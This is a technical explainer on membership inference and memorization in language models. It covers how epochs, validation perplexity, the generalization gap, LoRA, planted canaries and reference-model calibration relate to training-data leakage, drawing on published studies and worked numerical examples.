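They also varied the number of training texts, fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on Wikipedia text. The AUC was 0.870 with 10,000 texts, 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. The model saw each text the same number of times in every run, but with the largest set it had to fit 25 times as many texts as with the smallest, using the same number of trainable parameters.

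The number of trained parameters may also explain two findings about model size that look contradictory. Hou and colleagues found that larger GPT-2 models leaked more after five epochs of full fine-tuning, with AUCs rising from 0.60 for the smallest to 0.99 for the largest. (Their text also gives 0.89 for the smallest, so the size of the increase is uncertain.) Full fine-tuning trains every parameter, so the larger models had more parameters in which to store texts. *LoRA-Leak* kept the number of trained parameters roughly constant, and leakage on AG News rose with model size only up to about a billion parameters, then declined.

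Leakage also depends on the text used for fine-tuning. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a range of models for three epochs with the same recipe and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. For a fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the EZ score reached an AUC of 0.972 on XSum but only 0.733 on Wikipedia text. They suspect that Llama-2 had already trained on the Wikipedia articles during pretraining. If so, the first epoch of fine-tuning was already a repeat pass over those texts, and the model had less left to learn from them.

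How much an epoch changes a model depends partly on the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. The 0.972 on XSum corresponds to a TPR of 62.8% at 1% FPR, against 99.0% for the fully tuned Llama-2 in the table above. Both recipes used three epochs, 10,000 members and 128-token passages, but the run that leaked less used half the learning rate. That could explain the difference, although GPT-2 leaked about equally under both recipes.

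These comparisons show that the number of epochs alone is not a sufficient measure of leakage, but not whether the gap is, because the gap probably changed along with everything else. *LoRA-Leak* tests this more directly by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to change the gap while keeping the model, data and epochs the same. On AG News, raising the dropout rate from 5% to 95% reduced both the gap, from 0.059 to 0.014 nats, and the best AUC, from 0.765 to 0.610. On OAsst, 95% dropout gave almost the same AUC, 0.611, but with a gap of −0.018 nats.

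A negative gap means the model predicted the validation texts better than its training texts. Memorization cannot cause that, so the OAsst validation set was probably easier from the start. Developers can check for this offset by measuring the loss on both sets before fine-tuning, then subtract the initial difference from every later gap. The remainder, $M - G$, is the part of the gap that training produced.

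## Can a model leak while its validation perplexity is still improving?

Yes. *JUMP* (2026) measured held-out loss and leakage side by side in fine-tuned copies of LLaDA, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Its authors tuned the model on text from six domains for one epoch, for two, and for up to four. In the last case they kept the version that did best on loss. These are the averages over the six domains:

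| Training | Held-out loss | Gap | Loss attack AUC | *JUMP* attack AUC | *JUMP* TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 2.443 | 0.016 | 0.502 | 0.526 | 1.3% |
| Two epochs | 2.418 | 0.030 | 0.506 | 0.732 | 9.4% |
| Up to four | 2.345 | 0.085 | 0.527 | 0.902 | 46.6% |

Held-out loss was 2.445 before fine-tuning and improved in every row. Over the same rows, the study's own attack went from little better than guessing to identifying almost half of the members at a 1% false positive rate.

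The loss attack missed nearly all of this. In the normal model of losses, a gap of 0.085 nats and an AUC of 0.527 imply a spread of about 0.9 nats across texts. With a spread of 0.05 nats, the same gap would give an AUC of 0.90. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages and the better attack may detect more than a shift in the mean. Still, it shows that a very small gap can be enough for an attack that removes most of the variation across texts.

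Models that generate text from left to right also leak early. *SOFT* (2025) reports significant leakage from Pythia-6.9B after one epoch of full fine-tuning, and Ilić and colleagues found the same for GPT-2 XL.

### One perplexity, two models

In a long fine-tuning run, the gap usually keeps widening while validation loss first falls and then rises. Validation perplexity therefore follows a U-shaped curve and takes most of its values twice. The losses below are invented, and the AUCs come from the normal model with a spread of 0.5 nats.

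| Epoch | Validation perplexity | Validation loss | Training loss | Gap | Loss attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 24.5 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 3.08 | 2.73 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 22.2 | 3.10 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 24.5 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A developer who knows only that validation perplexity is 24.5 cannot tell whether the AUC is 0.56 or 0.87. Knowing whether the model has passed its perplexity minimum helps, but it isn't enough to rule out leakage, because the AUC has already risen to 0.69 by the epoch with the lowest validation perplexity.

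In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 10,000 instructions and answers and found that test perplexity fell, then rose. It was 4.67 before tuning, 2.90 after one epoch, 3.23 after three, 6.67 after six and 21.88 after ten. It must have passed 4.67 again between the third epoch and the sixth. At that point the model had trained on every text in the collection at least three times, yet it had the same test perplexity as before it had trained on any of them.

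### Secrets stored at the lowest validation loss

Evidence of early memorization goes back to small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained one with about 600,000 parameters to predict financial news character by character. They added a single sentence containing a made-up social security number to the 5 megabytes of training text and stopped training at the minimum validation loss. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

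To measure how far a model has memorized such a planted text (a "canary"), they rank it by perplexity among all the texts that they could have planted in its place:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible texts. For a nine-digit number, exposure runs from 0 to about 30, and each extra point halves the canary's rank. In a model trained on a tenth of the news, exposure was 3 after one epoch, which puts the canary in the top eighth of the billion possibilities. After three epochs it was 8, or the top 0.4%.

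They also trained on 5% of the news data, continuing past epoch 10, where test loss was lowest. Exposure peaked at the same epoch. Afterwards the canary ranked first out of a billion, although its estimated exposure fell slightly. This drop is weak evidence that overfitting stops leakage from growing, because a canary that already ranks first cannot rise further. In *LoRA-Leak*, ordinary training examples also kept getting easier to identify well after validation loss had started to rise.

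Learning a random number doesn't help a model predict other text, so the model can memorize it without any change in validation loss. One sentence in 5 megabytes of training data also barely changes the average training loss. Neither validation perplexity nor the generalization gap is therefore likely to reveal that a model has memorized such a secret.

Comparisons across models also suggest that perplexity is a weak guide to memorization. *The Secret Sharer* describes word-level models trained on Wikipedia with different settings, each with an eight-word canary planted five times in its training data. The correlation between test perplexity and exposure was only −0.32, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The model with the best perplexity had memorized the canary well enough for an attacker to extract it, while others with similar perplexity had memorized much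 less.

Real secrets can also leak from a model at its lowest validation loss. The researchers trained models on individual Enron employees' emails, stopped training at that point, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested. But they found no sign of memorization for the rarest canaries in Google's Smart Compose, an email completion model trained on billions of word sequences. A text that makes up one part in a billion of the training data may leave no measurable trace.

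### Three phases of fine-tuning

Planted secrets are an extreme case. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, followed ordinary text through long fine-tuning runs. They tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on three datasets: Wikipedia articles, the Penn Treebank (the same financial news) and 7,180 Enron emails. They compared three methods:

- full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter
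- head fine-tuning, which updates only the output layer
- adapters, which are small modules added to a frozen model, in a larger and a smaller size

The researchers ran each method for 20 epochs at each of three learning rates (0.00002, 0.0001 and 0.001), repeated every experiment three times and averaged the results. After every epoch they recorded validation perplexity and the recall of an attack that compares the tuned model's probability for a text with the original GPT-2's. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged at most 10% of non-members. Recall is therefore the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate, and guessing would give 10%.

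"Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods" plots the recall of a membership inference attack against validation perplexity and distinguishes three phases of training. In the first, fitting with memorization, perplexity falls while recall rises. In the second, memorization only, perplexity hardly changes but recall keeps rising. In the third, overfitting, perplexity rises again. The first phase was shortest for full fine-tuning and longest for head fine-tuning.

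The paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for where one phase ends and the next begins. It starts the second phase where the curve suddenly steepens, and the third where validation perplexity starts to rise. The start of the third phase follows a definite rule, while the start of the second is a judgement by eye.

The steep climb in the middle phase is partly due to geometry. Validation perplexity traces a U during training, and any smooth U is almost flat around its lowest point, so anything that grows steadily during training will rise steeply there when plotted against validation perplexity. Starting the phase where the curve steepens also guarantees a steep climb inside it. Geometry doesn't explain the experiment's further finding that the climb is long and appears with every method on all three datasets. Earlier work on BERT classifiers called this stretch the "settling phase"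 and suggested that training could stop anywhere within it. That may be fine for predicting new text, but the stopping point matters for privacy.

### Equal perplexity, unequal leakage

The same study compares models at similar validation perplexities. These results are for Wikipedia:

| Parameters trained | Number (millions) | Validation perplexity | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 124.4 | 23.05 | 19.2% |
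| Output layer only | 38.6 | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| Last transformer block only | 7.1 | 24.05 | 21.3% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 21.75 | 15.2% |

The first two models differ by only 0.04 nats in validation loss, but the attack identified more than four times as many members in the second. The output-layer model's slightly higher perplexity cannot explain this, because tuning the last block gave an even higher perplexity but a recall of only 21.3%. A model can also predict better without leaking more, since the smaller adapters had both the lowest perplexity and the lowest recall.

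Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the output layer leaks so much because it has many parameters and sits right where the model predicts the next word. The table is weaker evidence for this than for the unreliability of perplexity, because they chose the results to match on perplexity, not on the amount of training, and the output-layer model may have made more passes over the data. On the Penn Treebank and the emails, fine-tuning the output layer also produced a consistently larger generalization gap, so a developer who tracked the gap would have had a warning that validation perplexity did not give.

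The exposure of planted secrets differed just as sharply. The researchers put 50 copies of a sentence with a six-digit number into the training data. On the emails, full fine-tuning reached a validation perplexity of 24.82 with an exposure of 1.42, and the larger adapters reached 24.41 with an exposure of 14.54. These exposures mean that the secret ranks about 374,000th out of a million possible numbers in the fully fine-tuned model and about 42nd in the model with the larger adapters.

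### Can leakage rise while the gap stands still?

According to the appendix of this study, recall rises with the generalization gap for every method. This is hard to reconcile with the statement there that recall climbs in the middle phase while the gap stays almost the same.

The gap in this study is validation perplexity minus training perplexity, so if the gap and validation perplexity both stay constant, training perplexity must too. Taken literally, this would mean that the model became much easier to attack even though it had stopped improving, on average, on its training texts.

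A recall of 80% could not come from a few members changing a lot while the average hardly moves, because at that level most members score higher than nine tenths of the non-members. Such a pattern could raise recall slightly. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) warn about it in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a position paper without experiments.

More likely, the gap does grow in the middle phase, but by too little to stand out in perplexity points on a plot that also has to fit the overfitted epochs. Comparing each text's probability with the original GPT-2's cancels much of the variation in difficulty, so a small change in the gap can matter a great deal. In the normal model,

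$$\text{TPR at 10\% FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s} - 1.28\right).$$

If the noise left after the comparison has a standard deviation of $s = 0.05$ nats, recall rises from 20% to 80% as the gap $d$ grows from 0.02 to 0.11 nats. At a validation perplexity of 23, the gap grows from 0.5 to 2.3 perplexity points.

The noise level in this example is assumed, but the losses in *JUMP* show that a small rise in the gap can accompany a large rise in AUC. Converted to perplexity, the losses give a gap that grew only from 0.2 to 0.8 points while the AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.90. Both statements in the appendix can therefore be true if "almost the same" allows for a small increase. Plotting recall against the gap in nats for the middle-phase epochs alone would show whether they are.

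### What "memorization without overfitting" means

Papers that report memorization without overfitting often use "overfitting" for the point where validation perplexity starts to rise. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the first epoch in which that happens. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting by the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data, so a model overfits to some degree as soon as it predicts its training text better than new text. The experiments on ordinary text show that leakage starts before validation perplexity rises, but they do not show that it happens without a gap.

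"Memorization" is also an ambiguous term. Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a training token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction. On Wikipedia text, larger models had generally memorized a larger share of the training set before validation perplexity rose. But this measure is accuracy on the training data, so it includes tokens that a good model could have predicted without training on that text.

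A stricter definition, which Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, sets out, subtracts what the model would have managed anyway:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \mathbb{E}[\text{performance on } x \mid \text{trained without } x].$$

Without the second term, nobody can tell how much of the larger models' advantage is memorization and how much is better prediction. Another experiment by Tirumala and colleagues has the same problem. They trained a model once on a held-out batch, then returned to the normal training data. Accuracy on the batch fell and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. They interpreted this as larger models forgetting less, but larger models would have predicted more of the batch even without training on it. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Training on the batch several times before moving on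 raised the final level by roughly one percentage point, a small increase that must come from the repetition.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed two groups of training sequences through the pretraining of the Pythia models. The finished model could reproduce the first group word for word, but not the second. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the losses of the two groups separated within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of tokens in the memorized sequences, almost double the figure for the others. Scores on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at around the same step, so the model was memorizing while still learning the language.

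Each group had only 64 sequences, and Eichin and colleagues chose them by whether the model ended up memorizing them, so the memorized ones may have been easier to predict from the start. Their results contradict the finding that larger models memorize faster, but support the finding that larger models forget less.

Savine reports that lower perplexity in a fine-tuned model goes with more memorization. This refers to the perplexity of individual training texts, which memorization lowers by definition, not to validation perplexity.

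In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish memorization from overfitting in three ways. Memorization begins early and continues through almost all of training, whereas overfitting (a rise in validation perplexity) comes late. Overfitting is nearly always harmful, while some memorization helps, such as when answering factual questions. Developers can avoid overfitting by stopping training before it starts, but by then the model has already memorized a good deal.

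Researchers tested four models for membership leakage, from GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B, after fine-tuning them on three datasets and stopping early to avoid overfitting. The loss attack had average AUCs of 0.56 to 0.60 and caught about 1.2% of members at 1% FPR, barely better than guessing. The researchers' own attack measures how much more probable a text is than slight rewordings of it, then compares the result with that of a reference model. It had average AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94 and caught 39% to 61% of members. A developer who ran only the loss attack would have wrongly concluded that these models were nearly safe.

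Fu and colleagues exaggerate when they say that existing attacks are ineffective before overfitting. In their own tests, an older attack that uses a reference model had average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75 on the same models.

### When accuracy hides the leak

Some developers choose a model by its answer accuracy, which can leave leakage unnoticed for even longer than choosing by validation perplexity. Ruan and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions, and compared the model after three and ten epochs. Their membership attack used 500 training problems and 500 held-out problems.

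| | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Loss attack AUC | 0.585 | 0.722 |
| Loss attack TPR at 5% FPR | 12.0% | 22.4% |

Test perplexity was about four and a half times as high at epoch 10, an increase in loss of about 1.5 nats per token, but accuracy was slightly better. This state has been called over-memorization. Test perplexity depends on the probability of one worked solution, while accuracy depends only on the final answer. Each training step raises the probability of the solution in the data and lowers that of every alternative, including other valid ones. After ten epochs the model is very confident in its own solutions, which are often correct but rarely match the reference solution word for word.

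The metric used to select a model therefore affects privacy. In a run with the same method and learning rate, the model from epoch 2 had the best validation perplexity and the one from epoch 9 had the best validation accuracy. The epoch 9 model probably leaked far more, although the researchers ran their attacks only on epochs 3 and 10. Even the AUCs from those attacks may understate the effect of training on a problem. All the problems derive from two shared sources, so some held-out ones are probably similar enough to members that the model partly learned them too.

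## Does the relationship hold for pretraining, where most text is seen once?

Pretraining usually makes only about one pass over the data. Each batch is therefore new to the model, so the training loss logged during training is in effect a loss on unseen text and stays close to the validation loss. A gap appears only if someone measures the finished model's loss on its training texts. That gap is small, and early attacks could hardly detect it.

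### What one pass leaves behind

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The models had made about one pass over a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. For each of seven kinds of text, the researchers took 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set. Except on code, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model. On text from the whole Pile, the AUC for the largest model was 0.513 with the loss attack and 0.558 with an attack that used a reference model.

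The best AUC on code, about 0.7, was probably an artefact of filtering. Duan and colleagues had removed test documents that overlapped heavily with the training data. Most code files overlap heavily, so the remaining non-members were unusual, and an attack could score well by detecting unusual files.

They suggested two reasons for the poor results elsewhere. One pass over so much text may leave little memorization to detect, and non-members often share wording with members. In an average non-member Wikipedia article, about a third of all seven-word sequences also occur somewhere in the training data.

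The attacks might also have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), which later appeared as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a collection of web text. For each experiment, they drew a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it. Members and non-members therefore came from the same distribution, and about 64 of the 128 reference models had trained on any given text.

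They used LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. For each text, it fits one normal curve to the losses of the reference models that trained on the text and another to the losses of those that did not. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the target model's loss. Training 128 reference models for a large commercial model would be impractical, so the results give a rough upper limit on how well attacks using less compute could do.

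They first trained each model for one pass with 20 tokens per parameter, a well-known rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing:

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

A model can leak membership after a single pass, though not dramatically. Hayes and colleagues had expected about the same AUC at every size, because the data grew in proportion to the model. Instead, AUC rose and fell as the models got larger, and they have no firm explanation for this. The larger models reached lower validation losses, so validation loss would have been a poor guide to which of these models leaked most.

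### Adding passes

Hayes and colleagues also help separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of texts. For their 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training data. With half the data, it was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. Most of the increase from 0.620 to 0.744 therefore seems to have come from the second pass, not from the smaller number of texts.

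The comparison isn't quite fair, because that 0.628 comes from the middle of a run. In another of their experiments, a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs on 7 million texts had an AUC of 0.573 after the first epoch, while a model of the same size trained for only one epoch had 0.678. The researchers attribute the difference to learning rates. The learning rate had already come down by the end of the shorter run, but was presumably still near its peak after one epoch of the longer one. A checkpoint taken after one epoch of a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a model trained for only one epoch.

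By the tenth epoch the AUC reached 0.797. When trained on only 524,000 texts, the same architecture leaked membership far more quickly. The AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and it was close to 1 from the thirteenth epoch on. Fine-tuning datasets are usually even smaller, which helps explain why a few epochs of fine-tuning can expose most members.

A rising AUC does not guarantee that an attacker's most confident guesses are getting better. In both the 44-million-parameter and the 140-million-parameter model, the attack sometimes identified fewer members at very low false positive rates after later epochs than after earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues do not explain this. It may be partly noise, since a few extreme texts set the threshold at those rates and the attack often classifies the same text differently from one training run to the next.

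Duan and colleagues had already found that the success of membership inference attacks usually rises with repetition. They attacked 2.8-billion-parameter models that had each trained on 55 billion tokens of C4, some in one pass and others in up to fourteen passes over a smaller subset. Attack success rose roughly linearly with the number of passes.

Their exceptions came from SILO, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters, which they tested at several points in one training run. On HackerNews discussions, attack success rose for the first few passes, then levelled off or fell, while on DM Mathematics, a set of maths problems, it fell throughout. They suspect that the model lost details of the HackerNews texts, which made up only 5.9% of its training data, as it fitted the larger domains more closely. The maths problems consist mostly of digits and symbols, and the model still predicted them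 badly after several passes, so it may never have memorized individual problems.

These guesses are plausible but untested. Each extra pass over HackerNews also included a lot of training on other text, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition itself stopped increasing leakage.

### More text or more parameters

Changing the amount of text has a less regular effect than adding passes. Hayes and colleagues trained models with 140 million parameters for one pass over 50,000 to 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. It was low for the smallest sets because one pass over 50,000 texts, at 128 texts per step, takes only about 390 steps, which is too few for the model to learn or memorize much.

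The same rise and fall appears within a single training run. Duan and colleagues attacked Pythia checkpoints saved during one pass over the training data, taking the member texts for each checkpoint from the latest 100 steps. Attack success started near chance, rose steeply over a few thousand steps and then slowly declined.

Model size has a clearer effect when the data stays fixed. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models consistently leaked more when trained on 8.3 million texts. This suggests that leakage depends on how much a model can store relative to how much text it trains on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to express this relationship as a law in *How much do language models memorize?*

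They first estimated capacity by training small models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. They then trained models on sets of ordinary web text of different sizes, each text 64 tokens long, and ran the loss attack. They measured its success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members flagged. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The formula they fitted, as printed, is

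$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c_1\,\sigma\!\left(c_2\left(\frac{C}{|D|} + c_3\right)\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capacity, $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the constants are $c_1 = 1.34$, $c_2 = -0.034$ and $c_3 = -33.14$.

With these constants, the printed formula gives an F1 of about 1 for an infinite dataset and 0.5 for a tiny one, the opposite of what Morris and colleagues describe. Replacing $C/|D|$ with $|D|/C$ fixes this and also fits the dataset sizes in their tests, so the printed ratio is probably inverted.

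In the corrected version, the ratio approaches zero as the dataset shrinks. The sigmoid $\sigma$ then approaches 0.755 and the F1 approaches 1.006, slightly above the maximum of 1 because of the curve fitting. As the dataset grows, the sigmoid falls to zero and the F1 to 0.5.

GPT-2 XL's limited capacity explains this. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 5.6 billion bits. Spread evenly over 19 million texts, that is about 300 bits per text, or 4.6 per token. Over 171 million texts, it is only 33 bits per text, or half a bit per token, which differences in difficulty between texts can easily hide.

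Morris and colleagues tested the law by choosing dataset sizes that should produce particular scores in two larger models:

| Predicted F1 | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (124 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| 0.75 | 0.711 | 0.657 |
| 0.95 | 0.959 | 0.980 |

The predictions are good near the two ends and miss by up to nine points in the middle, where the curve is steepest.

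However, we can infer little from the law about training with a single pass. Morris and colleagues describe training each model used to fit the law for a million steps, with 2,048 texts per step, or about two billion texts in all. A model with a million texts would have seen each one about 2,000 times. This explains why the law predicts an F1 near 1 for small datasets, while Hayes and colleagues found weak leakage on such datasets after one pass.

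The law applies only to the loss attack, not to leakage in general. It predicts that the loss attack will be near chance at 7 tokens per parameter, the ratio behind GPT-2 XL's 0.55, whereas LiRA reached AUCs of up to 0.70 at 20 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues conclude that modern models, which they put at 100 tokens per parameter or more, have trained on too much data for the loss attack to work on an average text. The Pythia results are consistent with this, but a better attack might still detect leakage.

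### One document, two nearly identical models

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most direct measurement of what a single exposure does. It uses OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit that publishes its training data and recipes. AI2 trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage, during which the learning rate fell steadily to zero.

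Banaei and colleagues repeated the mid-training stage with the same texts in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. They compared the resulting model with AI2's released model, which had trained on everything except those documents.

To choose the documents, they formed 7,814 pairs, nearly all of real text. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data and which one stayed out. For each document $d$ they measured the gain, which in terms of loss is

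$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{twin}}(d) - L_{\text{retrained}}(d),$$

and then subtracted the gain of the document left out from the gain of its partner.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The researchers had searched AI2's training data for these documents and dropped any with a matching passage of 40 words or more. Each inserted document appeared once, which lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, or about a 2% increase in each token's probability. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real.

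It is far too small for the loss attack, which had an AUC of 0.519. With the twin as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 but a TPR of only 3.8% at 1% FPR. At that threshold, if only one candidate text in 500 were a member, more than 99% of flagged texts would be false alarms. An attacker would not have the twin, so these figures are close to the best case for this kind of attack.

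In the normal model of losses, a gap of 0.0221 nats implies a spread of about 0.33 nats if the AUC is 0.519 and about 0.02 nats if it is 0.767, so comparing with the twin removes more than nine tenths of the noise. The same model predicts a TPR of nearly 10%. The measured TPR is lower, probably because the sources differ. Non-member arXiv papers had the highest scores, so they set the threshold for everything else. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the average TPR rose to 16.5%. It was 52% for StackExchange posts but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers, because the papers' scores varied much more, although the average effect was about the same for both.

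Small effects are easier to detect across many documents. With 13 matched pairs, a standard statistical test would detect the training 80% of the time. A publisher with a comparable set of unpublished articles might therefore be able to show that a model was trained on its archive, even if it could not show this for any one article.

When Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full recipe for turning a pretrained model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697 because the noise grew.

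### Copies and forgetting

The researchers inserted some arXiv papers more than once, at different points in the run:

| Copies | Effect (nats per token) | Effect divided by its spread | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.61 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.88 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 1.50 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 2.21 | 79% |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32 copies, where it was 0.726 nats. From one copy to eight, the effect grew nearly sevenfold while its spread across pairs only about doubled, so detection improved quickly. The percentages for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so the threshold depended on one or two non-members.

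Repeating a few papers differs somewhat from training for a second epoch, in which every text recurs and all of them compete for the same capacity. Here the model saw millions of other texts only once, so the copies are closer to the duplicates in real pretraining data. A few hundred repeated papers, like planted secrets, would barely affect validation perplexity or the generalization gap.

Average attack results can hide leakage from duplicates in the same way. When Hayes and colleagues removed duplicates from C4, about 4% of its texts, the AUC fell only from 0.683 to 0.680. Because duplicates were such a small share of the data, we would expect little change even if they had been badly exposed.

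The effect of a single exposure also fades. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at 24 checkpoints during the run. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.084 nats, and at most 21% of that remained at the end. For documents inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.022 nats, and 82% remained. Both groups ended at about 0.018 nats. The high learning rate early in training made the effect larger for early documents, but it also had more time to fade, and in this run the two differences happened to cancel.

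Judged only by its final state, the model appears to forget nothing, whereas earlier studies had found that texts from late in training are easier to detect. The learning rate probably explains the difference. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, and Duan and colleagues attacked a checkpoint from before the end of the run, so in both cases the latest texts could still affect the model strongly. A falling learning rate may also partly explain why attacks on Pythia weakened as training went on.

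How much the model retains of the 4 trillion tokens from the first stage is unknown, because repeating that stage would have cost too much. Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate implies that a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits. An effect of 0.0221 nats on every token of the mid-training stage would take up about 1.6 billion bits, which fits within that limit, but the same effect on 4 trillion tokens would take up about 130 billion. This rough calculation suggests that most first-stage texts left a far fainter trace, unless they appeared many times, which is a good reason not to apply the mid-training figures to pretraining as a whole.

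### Papers the model never saw

The retrained model also predicted documents left out of its training data better than the twin did. Its loss on the omitted arXiv papers was 0.0421 nats lower, almost twice the 0.0232-nat reduction from training on a particular paper once. Its loss was also 0.0107 nats lower on omitted Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 nats lower on omitted StackExchange posts. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these differences, because two of AI2's own runs with different data orders differed by only 0.0001 nats on average.

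The likely cause is that about 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so the retrained model had learned more about how such papers are written. In the terms used for fine-tuning, the average gain on held-out papers, $G$, was 0.0421 nats, and the gain on members, $M$, was about 0.0653. Only the difference, $M - G$, is due to membership. A drop in validation perplexity on arXiv papers would have reflected $G$ but given no information about $M - G$.

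An attacker who compares the two models without suitable non-members would mistake this general learning for membership. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with StackExchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not have helped, because the difference between the two sources does not average out.

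## How does a reference model separate memorized text from easy text?

The loss attack flags clichés that were never in the training data, because any competent model predicts them well. It also misses training examples that stay hard to predict even after training. A reference model that never trained on a cliché also predicts it well, so comparing the two models' losses shows when the target's low loss can be explained without memorization.

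### Subtracting the difficulty

Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, call this correction difficulty calibration. In terms of loss, the attacker computes

$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

and calls the text a member if $\Delta(x)$ is below a threshold. Averaged per token, the reference ratio is $-\Delta(x)$. It is a ratio because a difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

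An invented example shows the effect:

| Text | Member? | Target loss | Reference loss | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disclaimer | No | 1.20 | 1.22 | −0.02 |
| Routine discharge note | Yes | 2.10 | 2.35 | −0.25 |
| Another routine note | No | 2.60 | 2.55 | +0.05 |
| List of rare drugs | Yes | 4.30 | 4.70 | −0.40 |

The member ranks ahead of the non-member in only one of the four possible pairs by loss alone, but in all four after the subtraction.

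*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for models trained on hospital notes to fill in masked words. One model was trained on notes that each began with the patient's name. Names are nearly impossible to guess, so its average loss on members was 2.14, compared with 1.61 for the model trained without names. The loss attack's AUC was lower on the model trained with names (0.561, compared with 0.662), but the AUC with a reference model was higher (0.960, compared with 0.900). That increase may be inflated, because the non-member notes had no names. The target model could have learned that notes begin with names, which would lower its loss on any note that does.

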